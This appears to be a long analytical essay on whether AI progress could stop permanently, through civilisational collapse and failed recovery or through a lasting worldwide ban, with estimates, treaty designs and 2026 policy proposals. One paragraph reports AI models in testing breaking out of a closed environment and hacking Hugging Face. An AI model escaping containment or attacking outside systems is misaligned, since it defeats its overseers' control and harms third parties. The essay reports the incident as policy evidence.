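To make a chip, survivors would have to heat quartz with carbon in an electric furnace to get crude silicon, turn the silicon into a liquid compound, and distil it until at most about one atom in a billion was an impurity. Then they would have to grow a single crystal, slice it, and print circuits on the slices with light. This takes good chemistry, steady power and very clean rooms.

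Simple chips need much less equipment than modern ones. In 2021, Sam Zeloof, an American student, made a chip with 100 transistors in his parents' garage, using roughly the same process as Intel's first processor. But he bought his silicon already purified and sliced, and much of his equipment was second-hand laboratory gear, so his chip is little evidence that survivors could manage the hardest steps. Still, a society that could make chips like those of 1971 would have restarted the industry. Engineers took 55 years to get from those chips to the ones of 2026.

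### Used-up coal and ores

Coal provided much of the heat and power for the industrial revolution, and miners have already taken much of the coal easiest to reach. Baum and colleagues expect later civilisations to be smaller than this one, mainly for lack of fossil fuels, though they caution that nobody can be confident of this.

The remaining coal is more plentiful than this suggests. According to the notes to *What We Owe the Future*, surface deposits held about 7,800 exajoules of energy in 2010 (an exajoule is 10^18 joules), compared with about 7,400 from all the fossil fuels burned between 1800 and 1980. One surface mine in Wyoming, North Antelope Rochelle, holds about 24 exajoules, more than half of what the world used between 1800 and 1850. Rodriguez notes that the same mine produced about 100 million tons in 2018, twice Britain's output in 1850.

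These reserves help only survivors who live near them, and they are shrinking. The world burns roughly 160 exajoules of coal a year. If all of that coal came from surface mines, the 2010 reserves would last about 50 years, so a collapse late this century could leave much less coal than one tomorrow.

Survivors without coal could use charcoal, which burns hotter and is renewable if the trees are replanted. Some Brazilian ironworks still smelt with charcoal from eucalyptus plantations. Growing the wood takes a lot of land, but a small population would have land to spare. Rivers could supply much of the electricity. Argentina and Brazil industrialised mainly on hydropower, oil and gas, although they could buy machines from countries that had already industrialised on coal.

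Metals are a smaller problem, because cities already contain large amounts of refined metal. Remelting aluminium takes about a twentieth of the energy needed to make it from ore. Steel is harder to reuse. Baum and colleagues point out that medieval European forges were not hot enough to melt iron, so survivors would need blast furnaces, which China had about a thousand years ago. Sulphur, which is needed to make sulphuric acid, is mostly gone from the easily mined volcanic deposits, but survivors could still extract it from pyrite, a common mineral, by a more difficult process.

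Shortages of fuel and ore would slow a first recovery, and could make it much slower in regions with little coal or forest, but they probably could not prevent it everywhere.

### Why industry began only once

Industrialization began only once, in eighteenth-century Britain. If that took a rare combination of circumstances, survivors might farm for tens of thousands of years without building an engine.

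Historians disagree about how rare the circumstances behind the Industrial Revolution were. Some think a large market was sufficient. Others add cheap natural resources, including those Britain took from its colonies. A third group adds a culture and institutions that rewarded invention. Baum and colleagues cite one historian who stresses Britain's high wages and cheap energy, which made it worth replacing workers with machines, and another who stresses the Enlightenment and the scientific revolution.

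Rome and Song China may have come close to an industrial revolution. From the first century BC to the first century AD, Rome had a growing population, rising coal production, long-distance trade and laws protecting property. Under the Northern Song dynasty (960–1127), China had blast furnaces, movable type, the magnetic compass and water-powered textile machines, and its farm output grew faster than its population. China's growth stalled in the thirteenth century, when the Song dynasty fell.

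Rodriguez gives these cases as possible evidence that industry could have started earlier. Baum and colleagues interpret much the same history in the opposite way, because the Chinese, Greeks, Indians and Romans all had advanced farming societies with large trading networks and none of them industrialised. Both interpretations fit the facts. Industry started only once, but this is weak evidence that it was difficult, because other countries copied Britain before anyone else had time to invent it independently.

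Survivors would have an important advantage over the Romans because they would know that engines work. Jehn (2024), in *How long until recovery after collapse?*, gives the example of the wheelbarrow, which Europeans could have built long before they thought of it. However, survivors could not borrow technology from industrial countries, as China did when it cut the share of its workforce in farming from about 80% to 25% in 50 years. After a worldwide collapse, there would be no foreign engineers to hire or machines to import.

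### Lost skills and stored knowledge

Small societies can lose skills. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from the rest of Australia about 12,000 years ago. Its people gradually stopped making bone tools, which disappear from the archaeological record about 3,500 years ago. They also stopped eating fish, and were disgusted when Captain Cook's men offered them some in 1777.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich attributes the loss of skills such as fishing in Tasmania to its small population. Most learners end up slightly less skilled than their teachers, and these losses accumulate. In a large population, a few learners surpass their teachers and others copy them, but a small population may have no such learners for generations. Some archaeologists dispute this account. They argue that Tasmanians gave up fishing because seals and other animals were better food for the effort, so stopping may have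 been a sensible choice rather than a loss of knowledge.

Techniques have been lost outside Tasmania too. People in Vanuatu's Torres Islands lost the ability to build seaworthy canoes and could no longer leave. Rodriguez finds it more troubling that builders largely lost the art of making concrete until 1824, even though the Pantheon's concrete dome was standing in Rome the whole time. Survivors of a collapse may not be able to relearn a technique from ruins alone.

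Unlike the islanders and the Romans, we have printed books in libraries all over the world. Rodriguez counts about 2.6 million libraries, about 700,000 of them in countries with no nuclear weapons and no nuclear-armed allies. The notes to *What We Owe the Future* give a much lower figure on a similar basis, at least 230,000, but from incomplete data. Even by the lower figure, many books would survive a nuclear war. Fire and damp would destroy some, but about 80,000 libraries are in countries with very dry regions, where paper can last for centuries.

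After the Second World War, Harvard's president, James Conant, asked his chief librarian about microfilming the most important books and burying copies around the country. The librarian planned for 500,000 volumes, but they dropped the idea, partly because they expected libraries in university towns to survive.

Books are better at conveying facts than skills. A manual can list the steps for growing a silicon crystal, but its readers may ruin hundreds of crystals before they get one right. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis, 2026) recommends "recovery kits" of essential knowledge, but notes that survivors would have to find a kit and understand it, perhaps after their language had changed. Researchers who design warnings for nuclear waste sites face the same problem. Survivors would relearn some practical skills through trial and error, as people first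 learned them, and could skip the experiments that their books described as failures.

### Surviving computers and AI models

Survivors of a collapse in the 2020s would have working computers with AI models on them, which no earlier society left behind. Some companies let anyone download the parameters of their models. A useful model takes up about 20 gigabytes and runs on a good laptop without the internet. Survivors could power the laptop with a solar panel, describe the scrap they had found, and ask the model how to make a generator from it.

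An AI model could partly fill the gap between facts and skills by suggesting what went wrong with a failed attempt. But it cannot demonstrate how to hold a tool, and small models make mistakes, which could be fatal to someone learning chemistry from one.

The help would not last long, because the memory chips in laptops can lose their data after some years without power, and other parts dry out or corrode. Enthusiasts still run computers from the late 1970s, so careful owners with plenty of spare parts might keep a few machines going for decades. In that time, survivors could use the models to train new engineers and write the most important instructions on paper. AI models would therefore make the most difference if people could recover from the collapse within a lifetime or two. Rodriguez finished her draft before useful models of this kind existed, so her estimate leaves them out.

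After several centuries, the chips would no longer work, but survivors could still study them. Early chips would be the most instructive because their features are large enough to see under an ordinary microscope. Those on Intel's first processor are about 10 micrometres wide, while the finest features of a modern chip are too small to see with visible light.

### Rodriguez's estimate

Rodriguez first estimates how long industry would take to appear if history ran again. Her best guess for the average wait is 10,000 years, roughly as long as farming existed before the industrial revolution. She assumes that industry has the same chance of starting in every year, which gives a 90% range of about 500 to 30,000 years. In her pessimistic case, Britain was lucky and industry would appear as soon as it did in only one history out of ten, which raises the average wait to 90,000 years.

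She then estimates how much faster or slower survivors would be than their ancestors.

| Difference from the first time | Effect on speed |
|---|---|
| Scarcer natural resources, but leftover machines and materials | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
| Surviving knowledge | 1.1 to 2 times |
| Faster population growth | 1.1 to 3 times |
| Surviving institutions and values | 5 to 10 times |
| Distrust of technology | 0.9 to 1 times |
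| All of these multiplied together | 2.7 to 90 times |

She rounds this to between 3 and 90 times as fast. Dividing the average waits by 3 and by 90 gives 100 to 3,700 years in her best-guess case and 1,000 to 33,000 years in the pessimistic one. Adding the century or so between electric power and chips hardly changes the longer estimates.

Finally, she assumes that only natural extinction could interrupt the recovery, at a rate of 1 in 870,000 per year, and gives humanity a 97% to 99.99% chance of recovering. At that rate, humanity has a 99.99% chance of surviving for 100 years, as she says, but a 96.3% chance of surviving for 33,000 years, so the bottom of her range is slightly too high. Using the looser limit on natural extinction, 1 in 87,000 per year, would lower the bottom of the range further.

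| Time to recover | Chance of recovery at 1 in 870,000 | Chance of recovery at 1 in 87,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 99.99% | 99.9% |
| 3,700 years | 99.6% | 96% |
| 33,000 years | 96.3% | 68% |

Her largest multiplier is for institutions and values, and she calls it very speculative. She reasons that religions and political traditions often outlive technologies by centuries, and that people would have got through the Middle Ages much faster if they had understood the scientific method. But hunter-gatherers whose great-grandparents had been scientists might keep little of that method. Without this multiplier, the slowest recovery takes about 165,000 years, and the chance of recovering before a natural extinction falls to 83%.

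The calculation also assumes that recovery is certain if people survive long enough. It ignores the possibility that a missing resource or skill could make industry impossible to rebuild.

Rodriguez calls the draft rough and warns that parts of it are probably substantially wrong. When she published it, more than two years after writing it, she had come to think stagnation somewhat more likely, mainly because of extreme climate change. Temperatures could stay high for hundreds of thousands of years, and if the heat made farming much harder than it was for the first farmers, humanity might stagnate for millennia.

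That is a better reason to expect a slower recovery than to expect none. The notes to *What We Owe the Future* put the lethal temperature for major crops at 40 to 50°C, a level that North America, Europe and China would not reach even with 15°C of warming. Crops can fail well below that temperature, however, and unreliable rain could be as bad for farmers as heat. Baum and colleagues cannot say whether greenhouse gases would help or harm the return of farming overall, because the gases also postpone the next ice age.

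### Less confident estimates

From a review of archaeological and historical evidence, Jehn estimates that going from hunting and gathering to modern industry would take about 5,000 years, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500. He allows roughly 2,000 years for farming to take hold and 2,500 for farming villages to grow into complex states, the typical time in 23 historical records from different regions. He adds 500 years for industry. These figures assume good conditions at every stage. Jehn thinks survivors would probably return to a pre-industrial level within a few thousand years but is unsure whether they would get any further.

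Baum and colleagues are more pessimistic. They think farming would very probably survive or return, but that industry, once lost, would have about even odds of returning. They present this as a tentative sketch and give no calculation. Besides fuel and the special circumstances in Britain, they worry about climate. Warm periods between ice ages come about every 100,000 years and last about 15,000, and perhaps only one in three is stable enough for farming to develop. Survivors might have only a few thousand years to develop industry before the cold returned.

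Greenhouse gases could extend the present warm period by 30,000 to 500,000 years, according to climate models that Baum and colleagues cite. If industry takes 3,700 years to return on average, with the same chance of returning each year, the chance that it returns within 30,000 years is over 99.9%. If it takes 33,000 years on average, the chance is only about 60%. Much of the gap between Rodriguez's 96% and even odds therefore depends on how quickly survivors could industrialise.

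Rodriguez's case is better supported, because survivors would have books, scrap metal and proof that industry is possible, and only one group would need to succeed. But there has been only one industrial revolution to learn from, so it would be rash to dismiss the pessimists, who give even odds of recovery. If their estimate gets a weight of 5% to 20% and Rodriguez's 96% chance of recovery gets the rest, the chance that a collapse would be permanent is about 6% to 13%. That applies to a collapse in which the whole world loses its industry. The chance would be much lower if a few countries kept their universities and power stations.

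### Repeated collapse

Even a successful recovery might not last. Civilisation could rise and fall for ever, always collapsing before anyone built advanced AI.

Bostrom thinks an endless cycle of collapse and recovery would need a finely balanced cause. It would have to bring down every advanced civilisation, whatever its politics or luck, or one would eventually escape the cycle. But it could never kill everyone. He also finds it hard to think of a plausible collapse that people survive but can never rebuild from.

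A first collapse would still suggest that the next civilisation is more likely to collapse than previously thought. The notes to *What We Owe the Future* give the example of someone who is 90% sure that a civilisation at today's level has only a 1% chance of collapsing within a century, but thinks there is a 10% chance that the true risk is 40%. This person's overall estimate of the risk is about 5%. If a collapse happens, Bayes' theorem raises the probability that the true risk is 40% from 10% to 82%, and the estimated chance that the next civilisation also collapses becomes 33%.

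Even then, a long run of collapses is unlikely. On the same numbers, the chance that the next five civilisations all fall within a century of reaching today's level is about 0.8%. The cycle would end if just one of them built advanced AI before it fell, and the present civilisation has come a long way towards that within a century of the first electronic computers.

A gradual decline is more plausible than an endless cycle. Each civilisation would burn some of the remaining coal and scatter some of the metal, leaving less for the next. Rodriguez thinks there are enough resources for one recovery or perhaps a few, but doubts there are enough for many. After several collapses, people might still be able to farm but not to industrialise, and progress in computing would then have stopped permanently. Bostrom's argument does not rule this out, because a gradual decline does not depend on a fine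 balance. But it would require several collapses in a row, and it would not happen if people learned to do without the missing fuels.

### A simulation of ten futures

Blanco and colleagues simulated cycles of collapse and recovery in ten imagined futures, running each 200 times over 1,000 years. In every simulated year, technology improves and a stock of resources shrinks, each by a fixed amount. Civilisation collapses if the stock runs out or a random disaster strikes. It then loses some of its technology and lies dormant for a few decades, after which a fixed fraction of the original resources returns and growth resumes.

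Seven of the ten futures collapsed in every run, two never collapsed, and one avoided collapse in about two-thirds of its runs. Civilisation was active for 38% to 100% of the time, depending on the future.

The ten futures are stories about different kinds of society, with no probabilities attached, so this does not mean that civilisation has a 70% chance of collapsing. The researchers also state that their values for collapse and recovery are "not based on empirical observation". Much of the outcome follows from the inputs. In "Living with the Land", for example, society starts with 600 units of resources and uses 2.5 a year, so it collapses after 240 years. It lies dormant for 100 years, restarts with 60 units and runs out again 24 years later. Repeating this dormancy and restart until year 1,000 gives 384 active years, or 38%, which matches the simulation. The two futures that never collapse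 use up no resources and face no disasters.

The simulation is more useful for comparing ways to make a society resilient. In most of the futures that collapse, the results depend mainly on how fast society uses its resources and what fraction of them returns after a collapse. Small changes near certain thresholds have large effects. In the "Sword of Damocles" future, the risk of disasters matters most.

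The results cannot show whether survivors would rebuild computing, because recovery is built into the rules. In the seven futures that always collapse, recovery begins after 40 to 100 years on average, and no collapse is permanent. Even the fastest recovery in Rodriguez's range takes about 100 years.

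## A lasting decision to stop

People could also choose to stop improving computers, a cause Harris left off his list. Governments might decide that more capable machines are too dangerous and ban building them. The possibility of a permanent ban is the main objection to his claim that there are only two doors, since a ban would prevent machines smarter than people without destroying civilisation.

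Bostrom lists four difficulties that such a decision would have to overcome:

1. Enough people would have to turn against a process of invention that now looks unstoppable.
2. The decision would have to bind the whole world, leaving no country or underground group able to continue.
3. It would have to last for tens of thousands of years and beyond.
4. The means of achieving all this would have to leave humanity much as it is. If governments relied on mind control or worldwide surveillance, they might transform human life as radically as the forbidden technology would have.

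Bostrom had in mind an end to all progress. Giving up one kind of machine is a much smaller sacrifice, so it should be easier to find enough support for a ban on AI. But governments would first have to agree on what they were banning.

### What to forbid

Cappelen and colleagues describe several possible bans. Governments could allow today's AI systems but forbid research into more powerful ones. They could forbid all machine learning, on the theory that the danger comes from any program that trains itself towards a goal. They could even forbid computing, for instance by outlawing programming languages. Or they could ban the production of chips that can train powerful models.

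A ban that allows today's systems would require the least of people, but its boundary is the hardest to define. Lawmakers often define it by compute, which is easier to measure than ability. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a US bill that would require government testing of any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The energy secretary could suggest a new definition, but only Congress could adopt it.

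Algorithmic progress weakens any fixed limit of this kind. If the compute needed to train a given model falls to a third each year, then a model that once took 10^26 operations would take about 4 × 10^23 after five years. Kaplan writes in a December 2026 essay for Anthropic that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train, so some leading models are already below the limit.

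The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI, proposed a much lower limit in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Under its draft treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would forbid training runs of more than 10^24 operations, about a twentieth of the number used to train GPT-4. It would also ban research into better training methods, because better methods would eventually make the limit ineffective.

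### Allowing chips and narrow tools to improve

Most people who want a ban do not want computers to stop improving. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent American ban on superintelligence, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Their bill defines superintelligence as AI that exceeds human performance across most tasks, or that could plan humanity's destruction or disempowerment. Casar said, "No one is coming to take away your ChatGPT," according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026).

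A worldwide version could let engineers keep improving chips, weather forecasts and drug-design programs while forbidding general systems more capable than people. Harris did not consider this possibility. It would avoid the halt behind his first door, because hardware and some AI software would still get better, and it would also prevent the smarter-than-human machines behind his second.

A ban would become harder to enforce over time, because the progress it permits makes the forbidden system cheaper to build. Suppose the system would cost $10 billion today and the cost halves every two years, which is slow by recent standards. It would cost about $10 million after 20 years and about $10,000 after 40. Inspectors would need to watch a few companies and governments at first, but after 40 years they would need to watch anyone who could spend $10,000.

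Narrow tools could also help people break the ban. A program that excels at writing software and designing experiments can speed up AI research even if it can do little else. Governments might respond by tightening restrictions on chips and research until the selective ban became a full halt. A full halt would be easier to maintain, because the forbidden system would not keep getting cheaper to build, but people would have to give up far more.

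### Detecting violations

Countries are more willing to give up a technology if they can tell whether others are cheating. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* points out that the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty covered nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water but not underground, where other countries could not reliably detect them. The later SALT treaties limited missiles, which countries can count using satellites. Satellite images cannot show whether a data centre is training a more powerful model or answering customers' questions.

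Chips are easier to track, since only a few companies can make advanced ones. MIRI's draft treaty would require monitoring of any group of chips with more combined computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s. At 40% of their top speed, 16 H100s would take about five years to perform 10^24 operations, but 1,000 could do it in a month. So inspectors would need to notice if 1,000 H100s went missing from a world stock equivalent to more than 15 million.

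Cappelen and colleagues mention proposals for chips with built-in monitoring that could restrict how their owners use them. This would help more with new chips than with those already sold, though most of the chips already sold should wear out within a decade.

Research is much easier to hide than chips. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspection system, and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of staff, until the early 1990s. An AI theorist needs even less equipment than a weapons laboratory, and might discover a better training method with pen and paper. But testing it at full scale would still take a lot of compute, which would give inspectors a second chance to catch the project.

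### Binding every country

A worldwide ban would have to hold in about 200 countries. If they acted independently, the ban would have an even chance of lasting 10,000 years only if each country's chance of breaking it was about 1 in 29,000 per century. Most countries could not build advanced AI today, but more could if chips and algorithms kept improving.

Whether a country stops depends largely on what it expects its rivals to do. The New Indian Express summarises a model of a two-country AI race by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In the model, the outcome depends on the gap between the countries, the advantage of winning, the harm from losing control of AI, and doubt about whether the prize exists at all. Both countries may stop, both may race, or both may prefer to stop but fear that the other will cheat. The leader may also stop while the country behind races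 to overtake it.

Whether governments race to build advanced AI depends partly on how dangerous they believe it is. Suppose a country would gain 100 units by building it first and keeping control of it, but would lose 1,000 if it lost control. Building it is worthwhile only if the chance of losing control is below about 9%. Two governments that put the chance at 1% will race. If both put it at 20%, neither wants to build the system even if the other has stopped, and they mainly need a way to check on each other.

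A treaty could therefore hold without goodwill, as long as every government that could break it stayed afraid. Relying on fear is a serious weakness over thousands of years, because a successful ban would prevent the accidents that keep people afraid, and later generations might decide that their ancestors had exaggerated the danger.

### The cultural plateau

Cappelen and colleagues use the term *cultural plateau* for a future in which humanity bans research that would make AI powerful enough to destroy humanity. They want the ban to hold for a few thousand years, and they see three challenges. People do not agree that AI threatens humanity's existence. Companies, governments and engineers have strong reasons to keep building AI, and these reasons grow stronger as people depend on it more at work and at home. Even if everybody agreed on the danger, each developer would gain most of the rewards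 of continuing, while the whole world shared the risk.

The lack of agreement is less of an obstacle than it was. The philosophers quote a 2024 interview in which Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that industries yield to the government in an emergency and that AI had not yet caused one. In September 2026 Amodei published an essay arguing that companies must slow down. But President Trump dismissed fear of AI as a "hoax" within days, according to The New Indian Express.

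The philosophers then describe three ways in which people might overcome these challenges.

After long public debate, the major governments might accept that extremely powerful AI is too dangerous to build. The philosophers cite as a precedent the abolition of chattel slavery, which people gave up although many had profited from it. The example is encouraging, but abolition was slow. Britain passed its main abolition act in 1833, and Mauritania abolished slavery only in 1981. Rulers might also ban AI to protect their own power.

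AI systems might themselves convince people to stop. The philosophers cite the legal scholar Peter Salib's argument that AI systems may not want to improve themselves. But a system able to persuade all of humanity to adopt a permanent ban would probably be advanced AI already, so the ban would come too late to keep Harris's second door shut.

A disaster could make the danger of AI obvious and give rival governments a clear point at which to stop. But small accidents, which are likely, rarely persuade anyone, and an accident enormous enough to persuade the survivors is unlikely. AI would also have to be clearly to blame, and the fault would have to be hard to fix.

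An incident in July 2026 was a small test of the last idea. AI models that OpenAI was testing broke out of a closed environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. AI was plainly the cause, but the failure looked fixable. ARY News' *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its testing only while it improved the security of its test environments. The incident helped lead to a petition and several bills in Congress, but not to a ban.

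By this reasoning, safety researchers who prevent a moderate accident may also prevent the ban that would have followed it. The philosophers accept this awkward consequence, but they do not conclude that anyone should let accidents happen. They want researchers to prepare to make political use of any that occur.

They give no single probability for a cultural plateau. In their worked examples, the probability ranges from 5% for a pessimist to 90% for a strong optimist, assuming technical limits have not already stopped AI.

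### Guns, clones and reactors

History provides many examples of people holding back from a technology, though they vary a great deal in strength.

Portuguese traders brought guns to Japan in 1543, and Japanese smiths were soon making them in large numbers. From 1607 the Tokugawa shoguns, the country's military rulers, brought gunmaking under central control, and designs changed little until American warships arrived in 1853. Noel Perrin's *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) made this a famous case of a society renouncing a weapon. Other historians object that the Japanese never gave guns up. Lords kept arsenals, and farmers used guns to drive animals off their crops. During a long peace, people had little reason to design better ones.

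By either account, this was a plateau that lasted roughly 250 years, until foreigners ended it. A worldwide ban on AI would leave no country outside it. But it would be far harder to enforce, because the shoguns ruled only one group of islands and tightly limited contact with other countries.

Human cloning is a better example of worldwide restraint. Scientists in Scotland produced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, in 1996, and a Chinese team announced cloned monkeys in 2018. Nobody is known to have cloned a person. The United Nations adopted a declaration against human cloning in 2005, but it isn't legally binding, so the restraint has come mostly from national laws and a widespread taboo.

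Thirty years without a known human clone is weak evidence that the taboo on cloning people will be permanent. Even a taboo with a 1 in 13 chance of failing each year would have about a 10% chance of lasting that long. Cloning is also much less tempting than AI, because a cloned child would bring a government no obvious power or profit, while AI could bring it both.

Nuclear power is much more valuable, and countries have been less consistent in restraining it. Cappelen and colleagues note that the United States has built no nuclear plant from scratch since the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, although two new reactors started up at an existing site in Georgia in 2023 and 2024. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023. China had no nuclear power until 1991 and now has more than 50 reactors. Fear of accidents greatly slowed the industry in some countries, but others carried on.

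The philosophers also cite the Hindenburg fire of 1937, which they credit with ending airship development. But aeroplanes were already replacing airships, and a German company flew a new type of Zeppelin in 1997.

Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, thinks such restraint is much more common than people assume. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), she lists valuable technologies that people have slowed or barely pursued, including genetically modified food, fracking, geoengineering and the genetic enhancement of humans. She finds human enhancement particularly interesting because countries have held back without any agreement to do so, even though enhancement might have made them more competitive.

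Her list is good evidence against the claim that people always build whatever is profitable, which is close to the first premise of Harris's argument. It is much weaker evidence that bans can be permanent. Biologists agreed in 1974 to suspend some experiments that combined DNA from different species, then resumed them under safety rules after a conference the following year. In another of her examples, American regulators barred human trials of vaccines against one dangerous group of bacteria in the 1970s and allowed them again in the 2000s.

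Cappelen and colleagues concede that none of their examples of learning from accidents has shaped technology for a thousand years, though nuclear reactors and airships are too new for this to be quite a fair test. Some older prohibitions have lasted far longer. Jews, for example, have avoided pork for well over 2,000 years. But other people went on eating it, and a ban on AI would fail if outsiders ignored it in the same way.

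### A permanent world dictatorship

A single world government could solve the problem of outsiders, but it would be terrible if it were a dictatorship. In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan argues that totalitarian states have usually ended because they lost wars or because later leaders stopped believing in the system, partly after seeing how much better other countries were doing. A world dictatorship would have no foreign enemies or richer neighbours, so it might last longer.

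Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will arise in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand more. He put the chance at 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not decline, and at 25% if only one country is left. So a world government set up to enforce an AI ban could greatly increase the risk of a lasting dictatorship.

A dictator might not stop AI, because it would be very useful for watching the population. But new technology could also help rebels, and a ruler with no foreign rivals would have less need of it. If one in five such governments would stop progress, and Caplan's 5% is spread evenly over the thousand years, the chance that one takes power by 2076 and stops progress is about 0.05%. That is the chance of a halt lasting a thousand years, so the chance of a permanent one is lower.

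Bostrom's fourth difficulty is especially serious here. Caplan thought that life extension and better ways of detecting disloyalty could both help a dictatorship survive, the first by sparing it the danger of choosing a new leader. A world whose rulers did not age and could detect disloyalty in their subjects would hardly have preserved the human condition. Three leaders of OpenAI, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, saw a similar problem in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They thought that stopping superintelligence would take something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail.

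### Proposals to slow AI in 2026

Three years later, on 28 July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". According to ARY News, it asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Altman did not sign it, but he said in an interview published the same day that companies might have to slow down to give society time to adapt.

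In September, Sam Altman expected the heads of the main AI laboratories to meet about a joint slowdown, according to Asianet Newsable's *Sam Altman Hints at AI Industry Pact to Slow Progress*, although antitrust law makes it risky for competitors to coordinate. Khaleej Times' *AI race only speeding up, not slowing down, say industry executives* (2026) reports that by October he thought "it is a good time to slow down", but the executives the newspaper interviewed doubted that anyone would.

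UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) compares more detailed proposals that Amodei and OpenAI published on 30 November. Amodei wants a law that would bar companies from using a much more powerful new model to improve its successors for the first 60 to 90 days. He also announced that Anthropic had postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. OpenAI wants a limit on how far AI may surpass people, and would raise it as safety methods improved.

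In Congress, a draft called the SAFE AI Act would let federal regulators hold AI companies to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, consider it the strongest of three serious proposals, but note that it has only one Republican backer and that most of it would not take effect for 18 months. California may act sooner. Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, describes a state proposal to cap the compute that companies give to AI systems doing AI research.

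Almost all of these are plans for a pause or a slowdown:

| Proposal | What it would limit | When the limit would end |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Casar's bill | superintelligence | never, unless Congress repealed it |
| The same bill | other advanced AI development | once a new federal department had staff and safety rules |
| MIRI's draft treaty | large training runs and research into better methods | once development could continue safely |
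| SAFE AI Act draft | growth in capabilities | when regulators decided |
| Amodei's plan | use of a new model to improve its successors | after 60 to 90 days, unless regulators extended it |
| OpenAI's plan | how far AI may surpass people | gradually, as safety methods improved |

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, organised by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025, is also conditional. It calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports building it. If those conditions were met, supporters would have no further objection, and progress would continue.

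Only Sanders and Casar's bill contains a permanent ban, and a later Congress could repeal it with an ordinary vote. The ban would apply only in the United States, though MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the bill would direct the government to seek international agreements and use export controls to stop development elsewhere. Executives who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years. The bill had little chance of passing in the Congress where it was introduced. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, but President Trump could still veto it.

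Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Amodei's view that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build AI first and he thinks people can build it safely. Casar replied that slowing down was not enough and that Congress must ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

### Talks between the United States and China

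No ban could work without China. According to The New Indian Express, Amodei's September essay set out four levels of possible agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. The US and Chinese governments have barely started on the first level. Axios reported in September 2026 that they had agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that after meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, Trump announced that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details.

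Neither the US nor the Chinese government wants to slow down AI. TRT Haber, the Turkish broadcaster, reports that China favours cooperation without a slowdown, and that Trump thinks slowing down would help China. In September Trump told the United Nations that he wanted no part in international regulation of AI. The next day, the heads of two leading AI companies asked the Security Council for global safety rules.

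### Would a slowdown mainly help the leading companies?

Critics suspect that the companies calling for restraint would gain from it. If every company slows down together, the leader stays ahead, and costly safety rules are harder on new competitors than on rich companies. TRT Haber reports that some commentators compare a joint slowdown to a "soft cartel". The investor Michael Burry thinks a joint slowdown would suit OpenAI and Anthropic because rivals are catching up, and that it may disguise a slowdown that is happening anyway.

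The companies' conduct gives critics some support. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) observed that Amodei's September plan committed Anthropic to only one step on its own, admitting outside evaluators, and that any real slowing depended on others. A month later, a leak revealed a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the bill might make it legally harder to keep a dangerous model off the market.

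Anthropic's six-week delay is a partial answer, since the company did slow down alone, if only briefly. UA.News reports a broader reply from the economist Alex Tabarrok, who argues that companies usually capture their regulators slowly and in private, whereas the argument over AI is public and most people distrust the industry.

Both sides could be right, because a rule can make the world safer and also protect the companies that asked for it. The leading companies might profit from a year in which nobody overtook them, so their self-interest makes a short slowdown more likely. It also makes a permanent ban less likely, because they have raised enormous sums by promising investors better models and would lose most of their value if they could never build them.

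### From a ban to a permanent end

A worldwide, well-enforced ban on more capable general AI by 2050 seems unlikely but possible. Companies and politicians now discuss limits that few of them would have considered in 2023, but the two governments that matter most oppose even a slowdown, and advanced AI may arrive before they change their minds. A 5% chance is a reasonable guess. Most such bans would let chips keep improving. If one in five also stopped chip progress, the chance of a deliberate halt to both would be about 1%.

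Few of these bans would last. If they survived for 250 years on average, as long as Japan's plateau in gunmaking, each would have about a one-in-three chance of ending in any given century. That average is probably too high, since Japan's plateau was unusually long.

A ban could still be permanent if humanity died out while it was in force. The 2022 tournament's median forecasts for extinction from nuclear war and engineered pandemics total about 0.1% to 1.5% by 2100. If the risk were similar in every later century, humanity would die out before the ban ended in roughly 0.3% to 4% of cases. Given the 5% chance of a ban, the chance of a permanent stop this way is between 0.015% and 0.2%. A taboo that grew stronger with each generation could raise that chance, but no known taboo has strengthened this way everywhere at once.

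## Whether continued progress leads to machines more capable than people

Harris's third premise is that computers and AI will end up smarter than people if nothing stops them from improving. He told his audience that any rate of progress would be enough, but that is mathematically wrong.

### Gains that never pass a limit

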